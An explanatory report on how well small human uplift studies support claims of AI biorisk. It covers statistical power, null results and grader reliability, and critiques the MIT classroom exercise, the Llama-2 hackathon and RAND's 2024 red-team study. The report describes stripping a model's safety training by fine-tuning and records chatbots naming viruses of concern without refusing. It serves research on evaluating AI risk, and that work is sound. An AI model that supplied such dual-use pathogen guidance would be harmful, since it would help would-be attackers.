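# The statistical adequacy of small human studies used as evidence of AI risk

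## What these studies measure and the statistics needed to read them

Human studies of AI risk are experiments that measure what people can do with an AI system's help, or how using one affects them. In some, novices attempt biology problems with and without a chatbot. Others time programmers, or check whether doctors lose skills after working with AI. Many are small, with a few dozen participants, sometimes ten, or a handful of expert graders. AI developers still weigh their results when deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards. Lawmakers and reporters also cite the results.

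How well a small human study supports a claim about AI risk depends on the claim, and judging this requires only a few basic statistical concepts.

### Why test people at all

An easy way to test a model is to give it an exam and count the correct answers, but what a model can do alone may differ greatly from what a person can do with it.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 adults in the UK read a short medical scenario, named the conditions that might explain it and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some were randomly assigned one of three chatbots to help them, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases.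 Participants using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than participants without one.

The losses came in two stages. First, users left some of the necessary information out of their opening message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely. The chatbots therefore mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Second, users often failed to include that condition in their final answer. The chatbots' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the chatbots.

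Those chatbots, including GPT-4o, are now old, and results with 2025 models are partly different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to people with little or no laboratory experience. AI helped them a great deal, but the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's solo score can also understate what people can achieve with AI, because a determined user can question several models for hours and check one against another, which a single-question exam doesn't capture.

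### Uplift and the control group

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Not everyone uses the word this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Safety Institute tied it to misuse by bad actors, while OpenAI had applied it to gains from one model version to the next. Despite its name, uplift can be zero or negative, as it was for the people looking for a diagnosis.

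Researchers measure the effect of an AI by randomly assigning participants to groups called arms. The control group is the arm without the AI, and it shows what people achieve anyway. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI probably differ in skill or motivation from people who don't, and those differences would get mixed up with the effect of the AI.

A chatbot's measured benefit depends on what the control group may use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies. The interviewees described some control groups limited to basic search and others with access to human experts. The same chatbot will look more useful when compared with basic search than with a human expert. Control participants may also break the rules and use a chatbot, which narrows the measured gap between the groups. This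 is harder to prevent than in a drug trial, where controls usually can't get the drug, because anyone with a browser can open a chatbot.

A human baseline is the measured human performance with which an AI model's score is compared. If a model outscores virologists on a written test, the virologists' scores are the baseline. This comparison doesn't measure how much the model helps its users.

### What kind of claim is at stake

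If one person with no training completes a difficult procedure with a chatbot's help, and the record is sound, that establishes an existence claim, meaning that something can happen. One demonstration is enough for this kind of claim, so the sample size doesn't matter. But it doesn't show that the chatbot made a difference, because the same person might have managed with a search engine and some free time.

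A claim that AI changes how often or how well people do something is comparative, so testing it requires a control group and enough participants to distinguish a difference between the groups from chance.

The real-world probability of harm also depends on how many people would try, how persistent they are, how many other steps they must complete and whether anyone stops them. A trial can measure the change at one step, for one group of volunteers, with the models available at the time. If AI doubles the chance of completing that step but another step still stops nearly everyone, the chance of completing both stays tiny. Conversely, one of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out the routes that nobody studied.

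External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and AI models. It is a particular problem in these studies because researchers cannot recruit actual terrorists. The participants are instead students and professionals, who have different motives and stakes.

### How many people a trial needs

Split twenty people into two arms at random, give neither arm any AI, and one arm will usually still do better than the other. So researchers ask how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw. By convention they call a result statistically significant if the answer is less than 5% of the time. (A study that tests many outcomes needs a stricter cut-off.)

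Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant effect when an effect of a stated size exists. The usual target is 80%. For a trial that counts successes, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of people in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

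Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates that the researchers expect without and with AI. The first two numbers are in units of standard errors. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the estimate to be significant 80% of the time. The term in square brackets is the chance variation in people's results. The denominator is the square of the gap between p₁ and p₂, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

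Take a task at which 20% of people succeed with the internet and 50% succeed with AI. That would be a large effect, a risk ratio of 2.5, where the risk ratio is the success rate in one arm divided by the success rate in the other. The formula gives

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.25) / 0.09 ≈ 36 per arm.

With 10 people per arm, the chance of detecting the same jump drops to about 13% using Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small counts. The most likely outcome is two successes in the control group and five in the AI group, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide about a third of the time. If two controls succeed, at least eight of the ten people with AI must succeed for the result to be significant.

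The 80% power target reflects a judgment, which Naqvi and colleagues trace to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, that a false alarm is about four times as serious as a missed effect. That weighting is hard to defend in a study meant to warn of a catastrophe. When missing an effect would have severe consequences, Naqvi and colleagues suggest 90% or 95% power, which would require 48 or 60 people per arm in the example.

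Many studies grade work on a scale instead of counting successes. For these the handy figure is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study has a stated chance, usually 80%, of detecting. Measured in standard deviations, the usual yardstick for how widely individual scores spread, it is about

2.8 × √(2/n),

where 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84 again and √(2/n) is the standard error of the difference between two averages. Ten people per arm can detect 1.25 standard deviations. To produce an effect that large, AI would have to lift the average user above almost nine in ten of the controls.

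Research on teaching gives a rough guide, though only by analogy, to whether effects are likely to be that large. Naqvi and colleagues report typical effects of 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations when researchers compare a course with no course at all, but only 0.1 to 0.3 when they compare two active methods. An uplift trial is closer to the second case, because it compares two aids, a chatbot and the internet. Zhang and colleagues show that the difference can still be large, but it is risky to design a trial that relies on this. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial with 110 people split evenly into two arms can detect an effect of a little over half a standard deviation.

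### When nothing shows up

Now suppose ten novices attempt a task with AI and none succeeds. It's tempting to conclude that people like them can't do it.

If the true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. At a rate of 26%, that is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. So ten failures rule out only rates above about 26% at the one-sided 95% level, and are still compatible with one in four would-be attackers succeeding. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 people with no successes.

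| People per arm | Detectable difference in average score (standard deviations) | Detectable success rate with AI, if 20% of controls succeed | Highest true rate compatible with no successes in the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 73% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 60% | 14% |
| 50 | 0.56 | 45% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 38% | 3% |
| 400 | 0.20 | 28% | 0.7% |

The two middle columns assume 80% power, but their formulas overstate the power of the smallest trials. With 10 people per arm and an exact test, the power to detect a rise from 20% to 73% is closer to 50%.

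The same caution applies to trials with two arms. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, if the study were repeated many times, would capture the true value in a stated share of the repetitions, usually 95%. If two out of ten participants succeed without a tool and five out of ten succeed with it, a simple approximation puts the interval for the difference at roughly −10 to +70 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the result isn't significant, but it also includes an increase from 20% to 80%. The result is therefore compatible with both a useless tool and one that greatly improves success.

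Some researchers instead report a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. It is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the statistical model and the prior (the analyst's starting assumptions about which values are plausible). In a small study, the prior can change the interval considerably.

A null result is more informative when the trial is large. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses per arm and found no significant difference between arms in how often people chose the right course of action. With that many responses, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, small enough to exclude a large benefit from those chatbots on those scenarios.

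### Why significant results from small studies run large

A statistically significant result from a study with only ten people per arm does not necessarily mean that the effect is strong, and the small sample is no reason to give the result extra credit.

In the example with 10 participants per arm, a result is significant by the exact test only if the arms differ by at least 50 percentage points. If the true difference is 30 points, an accurate estimate would be nonsignificant and counted as a failure, while every significant result would overstate the difference by at least two-thirds. The significant results would show an average difference of about 62 points, roughly double the true one.

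Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the exaggeration of an effect's size in significant results a Type M (magnitude) error. They measure it with an exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. At 80% power the ratio is a harmless 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem below 50% power, with the ratio rising from about 1.4 at 50% to about 2.5 at 17%. Below 10% power, a noticeable share of significant results also point in the wrong direction, which they call a Type S (sign) error.

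Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. Ten people are enough to show that a parachute works because the effect is so large. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people that was still too small for the effect it studied. It had seemed to show that very attractive parents were more likely to have a daughter first, by 56% to 48%, but earlier research on sex ratios made any true difference larger than one percentage point implausible. Gelman and Carlin calculated that if the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from a survey of that size would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign about one time in five.

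Button and colleagues brought low statistical power to wide attention in neuroscience with *Power failure* (2013), which found very low average power across the field and named inflated effects and poor reproducibility among the consequences. In *Power-up* (2017), Nord, Valton and colleagues reanalyzed the same 730 studies, whose median power was 21%, and found that power varied widely between subfields. There is no reason to expect power to be uniform across AI research either, so it has to be checked study by study.

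The exaggeration arises when researchers write up only the significant estimates, or measure a dozen outcomes and lead with the one that showed an effect. If they published every estimate and readers gave each the same attention, the overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel. Pre-registration, which means publicly recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the data, makes it easier to spot when a team has picked its lead outcome after seeing the results.

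*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* criticizes Gelman and Carlin's remedy, arguing that their ratios do little to help people design studies or interpret results. It prefers, among other measures, the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that could reach significance. In the example, that is the 50-point gap. One advantage of this measure is that researchers can compute it without guessing the true effect.

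### What unreliable grading costs

A plan or an essay has no single right answer, so someone has to grade it. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different graders agree when they score the same work. *We need to talk about reliability* (Matheson, 2019) defines reliability more generally as the share of the total variation in scores that doesn't come from measurement error. A reliability of 1 means that all the variation reflects real differences, while 0.5 means that half of it is error.

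Noise spreads the scores out, and the same true difference then looks smaller against the wider spread. For a comparison of two groups, *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the relation

observed effect = true effect × √reliability,

with both effects in standard deviations. At a reliability of 0.5 the observed effect shrinks to 71% of the true one. Since the required number of people grows with one over the square of the effect, the study needs twice as many. A trial that needs 63 people per arm to detect half a standard deviation with perfect grading needs 126.

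Hiring another grader can be cheaper than recruiting more participants. If two graders with a reliability of 0.5 score everything independently and the researchers average their marks, the reliability of the average rises to 0.67. The study then needs one and a half times as many participants as it would with perfectly reliable scoring, instead of twice as many. Perkins, Wyatt and Bartko (2000) modelled this trade-off for clinical trials in *Penny-wise and pound-foolish*, where more reliable rating lowers the cost by reducing the number of patients needed.

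A published reliability figure doesn't automatically carry over to a new group of people. Matheson gives the example of a bathroom scale, which can reliably distinguish a brick from a feather but not one brick from another. Similarly, a marking scheme that cleanly separates professors from first-year students may be nearly useless for distinguishing among first-year students. An uplift trial that recruits only novices also has to distinguish among people of similar skill.

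More participants can make up for random disagreement between graders, but not for bias. If graders can tell which answers had AI help, or simply prefer fluent prose, they may score one arm higher throughout. A larger trial would then give a more precise estimate that still includes this bias.

### Counting answers and counting people

Ten people who each answer fifty questions produce 500 answers. That isn't the same as 500 people answering one question each, because a strong participant tends to do well on question after question. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the data, and when observations are related it is smaller than the raw count. To find it, divide the raw count by

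1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of observations in each cluster (here, the answers from one person) and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster.

If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, and the 500 answers carry about as much information as 46 independent ones. Asking the same ten people more questions would barely help, because the effective sample size could never exceed 10 / 0.2 = 50. Clusters can also be teams or school classes. Naqvi and colleagues warn that four classes of 30 students, 120 people in all, may carry only as much information as 40 to 60 independent students. Ignoring the clustering makes confidence intervals too narrow.

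The formula fits trials in which each cluster belongs wholly to one arm. Some studies instead switch each participant between conditions, as Zhang and colleagues did with the ten people from non-scientific backgrounds who answered their written and multiple-choice questions over two months. This design is more efficient because a person's general ability affects both conditions and largely cancels out, but differences in how much each person benefits from AI remain. If those differences are large, ten people provide only ten measurements of the benefit, however many questions they answer.

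## The 2023 MIT classroom exercise and the hackathon that followed

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) describes an MIT class exercise in which students without a scientific background investigated whether chatbots could help people like them cause a pandemic. ("Dual-use" means usable for good or harm.) Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who has long warned about engineered pandemics, conceived the study.

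### Three groups and one hour

Students and instructors without graduate-level training in the sciences formed three groups of three or four. Each group shared one computer for the chatbots, which included GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing and Bard. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices. The data were the reports each group gave after 60 minutes on what it had learned from the chatbots and other sources, and how much effort it took to get the chatbots to answer.

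The groups reported that the chatbots named four viruses of concern, outlined how scientists obtain such viruses and pointed to published methods, mostly without refusing. Soice and colleagues judged that an expert would have picked the same viruses and methods, although the chatbots missed an important obstacle with one of the four. The students ran out of time before they could ask for help with an actual procedure, and nobody did any laboratory work.

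The Methods section calls this "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments" and acknowledges that the team neither repeated prompts nor kept detailed records. The abstract is much bolder, concluding that once someone credibly identifies viruses capable of causing a pandemic, language models will make them "widely accessible", even to people with little laboratory experience. The condition matters because Soice and colleagues also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, which they attributed mainly to the lack of a suitable publicly known virus. Even with that condition, the abstract bases a forecast about the general public on three group reports.

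The sample size is effectively three groups, because students who share a computer don't produce independent results. Even if all three groups succeeded at some part of the task, the true success rate for such groups could be as low as 37%, since at that rate all three would succeed about 5% of the time. The groups also came from a single course in which experts had already talked to the students about biological risks, so they were not typical beginners.

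### The hackathon

Four months later, several of the same people, including Soice and Esvelt, published a second study. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) was about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behavior, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

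The team recruited 17 people around Boston through professional networks. Some knew no biology, and others were graduate students in synthetic biology. They played would-be bioterrorists trying to obtain a historical virus. The team chose this virus because existing immunity makes it unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today. Each participant spent one to three hours prompting two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B, then the largest open-weight model, and searched the web as needed. The "Base" version had its safeguards, while the "Spicy" version had extra training to remove them.

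Participants had to state their bad intentions openly because Gopal and colleagues wanted to imitate a future model with dependable safeguards, and the safeguards on 2023 models worked reliably only against blatant requests.

The Base version almost always refused, and the Spicy version nearly always tried to answer. All but one participant reported that Spicy was much more helpful. If all 17 gave an opinion, that is a 16-to-1 split, and if participants had no real preference, a split that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 3,000 tries. So 17 people were plenty for this comparison. But the comparison measures the model's willingness to answer, and Gopal and colleagues reported that the Base version had the same capabilities despite its refusals.

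Judging whether participants had learned enough was harder. The team privately mapped several routes to the virus, listed the key information needed for each, and checked the chat logs against those lists. No participant obtained everything needed for any route, though one came very close. Zero successes among 17 people is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%, or up to 24% counting only the 11 who followed the instructions closely.

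Where participants had missed an item, the researchers asked the Spicy model themselves, and it could produce the information every time. They also reported that it could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognize and ignore its false answers. But someone who can recognize the false answers is already close to being an expert, and the researchers had the checklist. Their follow-up shows that the model contained the information, but not that a novice could get it.

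Outsiders also cannot check the scoring. The same team designed the checklist, ran the event and processed the logs, then withheld the checklist and most of the logs because publishing them might help an attacker. That is a good reason, but readers have to rely on the team's judgment of what "very close" means.

### The missing control group

Everyone in both studies had chatbots and the web. Nobody had only the web.

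This is the main flaw in both, because their conclusions are about access, and a chatbot makes something "widely accessible" only if it becomes easier to get than it was before. Gopal and colleagues noted that online resources and scientific publications contain enough information to map out several routes, so an expert could already find it. It was unclear how much of the checklist a non-expert would complete in three hours with a search engine. The chatbot users would not necessarily have done better. Bean and colleagues' participants were worse at identifying medical conditions with chatbots than without them, and Gopal and colleagues found that Llama-2's invented facts and citations wasted considerable time.

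Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection, writing that they weren't claiming the models provide information nobody could otherwise get. They argued that models make complex subjects quicker to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt something when it looks easy. That is plausible, and will be familiar to most people who have learned something from a chatbot. But researchers can measure ease by recording how many items people find and how long they take, and an internet-only group would have supplied the comparison.

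An internet-only control arm would not have made studies of this size adequate, however. If the classroom exercise had included three internet-only groups, and every chatbot group had succeeded while every internet-only group failed, a two-sided exact test would have given a p-value of 0.10. No result could therefore have reached statistical significance. Splitting the hackathon's 17 participants into arms of eight and nine would have given a minimum detectable effect of about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a comparison between two sources of information.

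The existence claims are better supported. The classroom exercise supports the claim that chatbots available in mid-2023 would give people without scientific training relevant and often accurate information about dangerous viruses. Its thin records weaken this evidence somewhat, but anyone with access to the same models could have checked the claim by asking them. The hackathon more firmly supports the claim that someone with a model's weights can undo its safety training, because the team kept chat logs and published pairs of replies from the original and modified versions.

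Within days, jefftk (2023), an employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organization where several members of the hackathon team worked, made a similar distinction in a personal blog post, *Public Weights?*. jefftk argued that it was unclear which of two messages the paper was meant to convey. One was that publishing weights lets others strip out the safeguards, which jefftk thought the paper had shown pretty well. The other was that current models without safeguards already help people find the key information for causing a pandemic. The team could have learned whether a model was willing and able to answer by asking it. Bringing in participants made sense only for the second message, which also required a comparison group without a language model. jefftk guessed that such a group would have done quite a bit worse. A prediction market gave that outcome a 17% chance.

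### From preprint to press release

The classroom preprint came out on June 6, 2023, and the press covered it within ten days. Axios' *Another AI threat* described the participants as undergraduates, a detail that isn't in the paper, and an MIT News summary then repeated it. Axios did warn readers that designing a virus on a screen is not the same as making one in a laboratory. Business Insider's *AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens* (2023) followed the next day and drew on Axios. Its headline called the pathogens new, but all four were already well known to science.

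Other retellings treated access to information as the ability to use it. The Decoder's headline was *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, and its article credits the study to "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", presumably because MIT is in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In September the Washington publication Roll Call reported that students "showed they could design a deadly new pandemic outbreak in an hour" and had written the study themselves, though Esvelt had drafted it with some help from GPT-4. The surviving version of that article is the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Threats Like AI-Aided Bioweapons Confound Policymakers*. Science|Business was more careful, reporting that the chatbots had left out key steps and quoting a skeptic who pointed out that laboratory skills take years to acquire.

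The preprint reached Congress almost as quickly. On June 22 Senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits and investigates for Congress, to assess the harms of generative AI. Their letter (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023) cites the preprint in a footnote as one of three sources for a sentence about chemical and biological weapons. None of the letter's 13 questions, which cover subjects from training data to energy use, mentions biology. FedScoop's *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment* reported that the agency agreed to do the review. The senators used the exercise as supporting material, but the letter doesn't show that it led to the review.

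The link to other official activity that year is weaker still. Markey and Senator Ted Budd introduced two bills on AI and biosecurity on July 18, and the announcement from the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2023) refers to "increasing warnings" without naming the exercise. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the Senate a similar warning later that month, but he was drawing on Anthropic's own research with outside collaborators. In November Inglesby (2023), who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD* that early studies by nongovernmental teams were "quite worrying". He had received briefings on the studies but didn't identify them in that passage, so they may or may not have included the MIT studies.

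A different demonstration did reach the White House. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a dangerous pathogen and put the unassembled materials in test tubes, which a colleague took to a meeting on biological risks. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes the biochemist and former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande carrying a box that appears to hold the same test tubes into a briefing for officials. An expert prepared this demonstration, so it is not evidence of what students can do or of the classroom exercise's influence.

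The most direct official use came in February 2025, when Budd and Markey introduced a bill with the same title as one of the two 2023 bills. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025) cites as background a study "conducted by students" at MIT which found that chatbots can help people without laboratory training develop pandemic viruses. The exercise is therefore part of the stated case for the bill, though it may not be why the senators first proposed it. The press release does not mention the experiments with control groups that OpenAI and the research organization RAND had each published by then.

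### Following the footnotes

Policy papers on open-weight models also cited the exercise. One was *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In *Propaganda or Science* (November 2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn traced every citation about biological risk they could find in that paper back to its evidence.

1a3orn asked whether there is evidence that language models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere, and whether a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If nearly all the difficulty lies in materials, equipment and practical skill, even a perfect source of information removes very little of it.

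Some of the citations were background on what AI could do in chemistry. Others led to statements by AI developers. Anthropic, for example, had judged that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor compared with the internet alone, and that the effect was probably small at the time but growing. 1a3orn considered this the best evidence among the citations but objected that Anthropic had published only its conclusion, without the data. Another citation was an overview of AI and biological misuse, which contained no experiments and described the risks as largely speculative. The overview cited the classroom exercise, as did a statement from a biosecurity meeting that the policy paper also relied on.

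That left the exercise as the only experiment on the question in the chain of citations. Four or five references that lead back to a single classroom provide much less evidence than the same number of separate studies would, but a reader might have mistaken them for separate pieces of evidence.

The claims also became stronger as others cited the exercise. 1a3orn quotes a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that cites the exercise to support the claim that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. The students never got as far as asking a chatbot to take them through a procedure.

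1a3orn then applied the defense of the hackathon to Google search. Search also lets people assess ideas quickly and spares them from combing through journals, yet hardly anyone would ban it for that reason. 1a3orn's broader complaint was that none of the published experiments could have found open models safe in this respect. This is largely right for the two MIT studies. Because they had no control group, a chatbot no more useful than a search engine could have produced the same alarming list of answers.

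However, 1a3orn's own evidence on substitution was no better, because it also lacked a control group. The claim that a non-expert could easily find most of the alarming material rested on a handful of searches by someone who already knew what the chatbots had told the students.

The essay also noted that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had supported many of the organizations involved, and suggested that it may have wanted citations to support a policy it already favored. A commenter who had worked at a research organization with the same funder replied that, as far as they knew, Open Philanthropy had never asked them to work on anything specific. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute behind a paper that 1a3orn cited for the opposite view. The lack of a control group is a flaw regardless of who funded the work.

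One of the hackathon paper's authors replied in the comments under 1a3orn's essay, speaking personally and not for the team. The author agreed that a Google search control would have made the paper substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed one beforehand but decided against it "for various reasons". The author also accepted that the paper doesn't establish that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts.

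But the author stood by the argument about future models. It held that a language model is useful because it acts as a cheap expert tutor, even though its knowledge already exists in textbooks. The author asked whether people who were confident that models wouldn't help with bioweapons would also bet that models would have roughly no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years, and if not, what made weapons different. 1a3orn replied that a tool that sped up all laboratory work equally, including terrorists', might still be good for the world overall.

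Given how quickly AI has improved since 2023, the author had the stronger argument about where capabilities were heading, but the hackathon added little to that argument. Gopal and colleagues wrote that they could simulate a more capable model by extrapolating from what Llama-2 did. They based that extrapolation on the general trend in AI, not on anything the 17 participants had done.

Other commenters objected that 1a3orn had misread the policy paper, which was about future "highly capable" models and stated in a footnote that it was not claiming existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the distinction had deserved more attention, but argued that the paper shifted between existing and future models, making factual claims about models that might be far off while recommending what developers and governments should do soon. One of the policy paper's coauthors disputed other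 points but agreed that the criticism of its biological sources was valid.

The hackathon author wrote that the team was considering adding a control group after the fact, and hoped that more rigorous studies by RAND and others would clarify the risk in the coming months.

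## RAND's 2024 planning experiment with teams of three

In January 2024, RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which had the control group that both MIT studies lacked. Teams of researchers played malicious groups and wrote plans for a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts graded the plans, and those written with a model scored slightly lower on average. RAND's publicity, the staff of a congressional commission and a think tank all cited this as evidence that the models of the time did not add to the danger. But the main comparison used twelve plans, only four of them from the control group.

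### Who was on the teams

The 45 participants, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, worked in teams of three. Twelve of the 15 teams formed the core of the experiment. RAND suggested that each of these 12 teams include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to working with language models.

The experiment used four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one core team had only the internet, one had the internet and model A, and one had the internet and model B, so each arm had four teams. Mouton and colleagues kept the models anonymous so that readers wouldn't draw conclusions about particular products.

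The other three teams all worked on the third scenario with access to a language model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. RAND added the last team partway through, after noticing that the core teams were struggling to get useful answers. Its members knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations. None of these three teams had an internet-only counterpart with similar experience.

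Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours, which helps explain why there were so few teams. The teams did no laboratory work, and graders scored only their written plans.

### How the experts graded the plans

Four experts in biology and four in security graded every core plan, each within their own field, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues then combined the average grades into one viability score:

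viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This geometric mean gives a lower score than an ordinary average would when a plan is strong on one side and weak on the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of 2.37 instead of 2.88.

The graders first scored the plans on their own and then met for two days. For each plan, the grader who had given the lowest score explained why, then the one who had given the highest did the same, and then the rest added anything new. Afterwards everyone submitted a final score, without having to reach a consensus.

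Mouton and colleagues wrote that the graders mostly agreed from the start and that discussion changed the scores only modestly. They published no inter-rater reliability coefficient, so readers can't tell how much of the variation between plans was grading error. They reported that the formal process lowered scores by more than 0.50 on average, over twice the difference they found between teams with and without a model. An equal drop across all plans wouldn't bias the comparison, but a drop of this size shows that the grading procedure could change a score by half a point. Two of the graders worked at RAND and two had ties to Gryphon, the organizations that supplied the participants. The report doesn't mention hiding from graders which teams had a model.

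### The scores

| Viability score | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Mean | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |
| Difference from internet only | | +0.12 (p = 0.87) | −0.56 (p = 0.25) |

Together, the eight core teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the control group. The p-value was 0.64, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about two times in three.

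The 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about −1.25 to +0.80 points. The data are therefore compatible with the models making plans a good deal worse or raising the average score from 3.5 to 4.3.

Teams with model A scored 0.88 points above the control group on operational feasibility (p = 0.14), the largest difference in the models' favor. They did better in three scenarios and tied in the fourth. Mouton and colleagues reasonably warned that this difference may be due to chance, since they had compared two models on two criteria. But the interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to +2.3 points, so a large benefit is also possible.

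When an arm has four teams, one unusual team can change the result. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of the exercise, and Mouton and colleagues suspected that it had underperformed. Excluding that scenario changes the models' overall effect from −0.22 to −0.57.

### Forty-five people, twelve results

Each team of three wrote one plan, so the unit of analysis is the team, and the core comparison has twelve observations. The members can't be counted separately because one person's skill in biology, or one person's misunderstanding, affects the plan they all share. Having eight graders makes each plan's score more precise but doesn't increase the number of observations.

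Mouton and colleagues correctly ran their tests on team scores, but readers have sometimes counted individual participants instead. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) lists the sample size as 45 and describes OpenAI's trial of the same month, in which 100 people worked individually, as more than twice as large. OpenAI's trial was more than eight times as large by number of independent results.

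For four teams against four, the usual formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 2.8 × √(2/4), or about two standard deviations. The formula underestimates the effect for samples this small, and an exact calculation gives about 2.4. An effect that large would put the average team with a model above 99% of the teams without one, an improvement that hardly any tool for office work produces.

Pooling the two models makes the test somewhat more sensitive. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of roughly 1.0 point, but that is the critical effect size (the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant), not the minimum detectable effect. If the models had raised scores by a full point, the study would have missed it about half the time. The true effect had to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

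RAND also estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Its own figures suggest that this estimate is too low. With 120 teams, the same difference would still have a p-value of about 0.12, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take nearly 400 teams, or about 1,200 people.

### The team that joined late

The team of language-model specialists scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams and nearly double the 2.81 average of the two core teams that had a model in the same scenario. The model apparently contributed little, because after reading the chat logs and talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues attributed its success in biology mainly to diligent reading of published research. The two inexperienced teams scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the lowest. Mouton and colleagues inferred that who was on a team appeared to matter more than whether it had a model.

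That may well be true, but the star team is weak evidence for it. It started and finished later than the others, and only four experts graded its plan, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by half a point on average. With the same deduction, it drops to second place overall, behind a core team that used model A in the second scenario. A test of its score against the three core teams in its own scenario gives a p-value of about 0.09, or 0.14 after the deduction. Even a significant gap wouldn't show whether expertise, timing or grading was responsible, because the team differed from the rest in all three.

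In a rough check of the core teams' viability scores, about 13% of the variation is associated with the arm and about half with the scenario. The remaining 38% includes differences between the people on the teams, grading error and luck. Access to a model therefore seems to have explained little of the variation, but twelve scores are not enough to separate the effect of team composition from the rest. RAND would have needed several teams of each type in every arm to do that.

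If team composition matters that much, the main finding is weaker, because large differences between teams would hide a moderate effect of the model.

### From no significant difference to "not capable"

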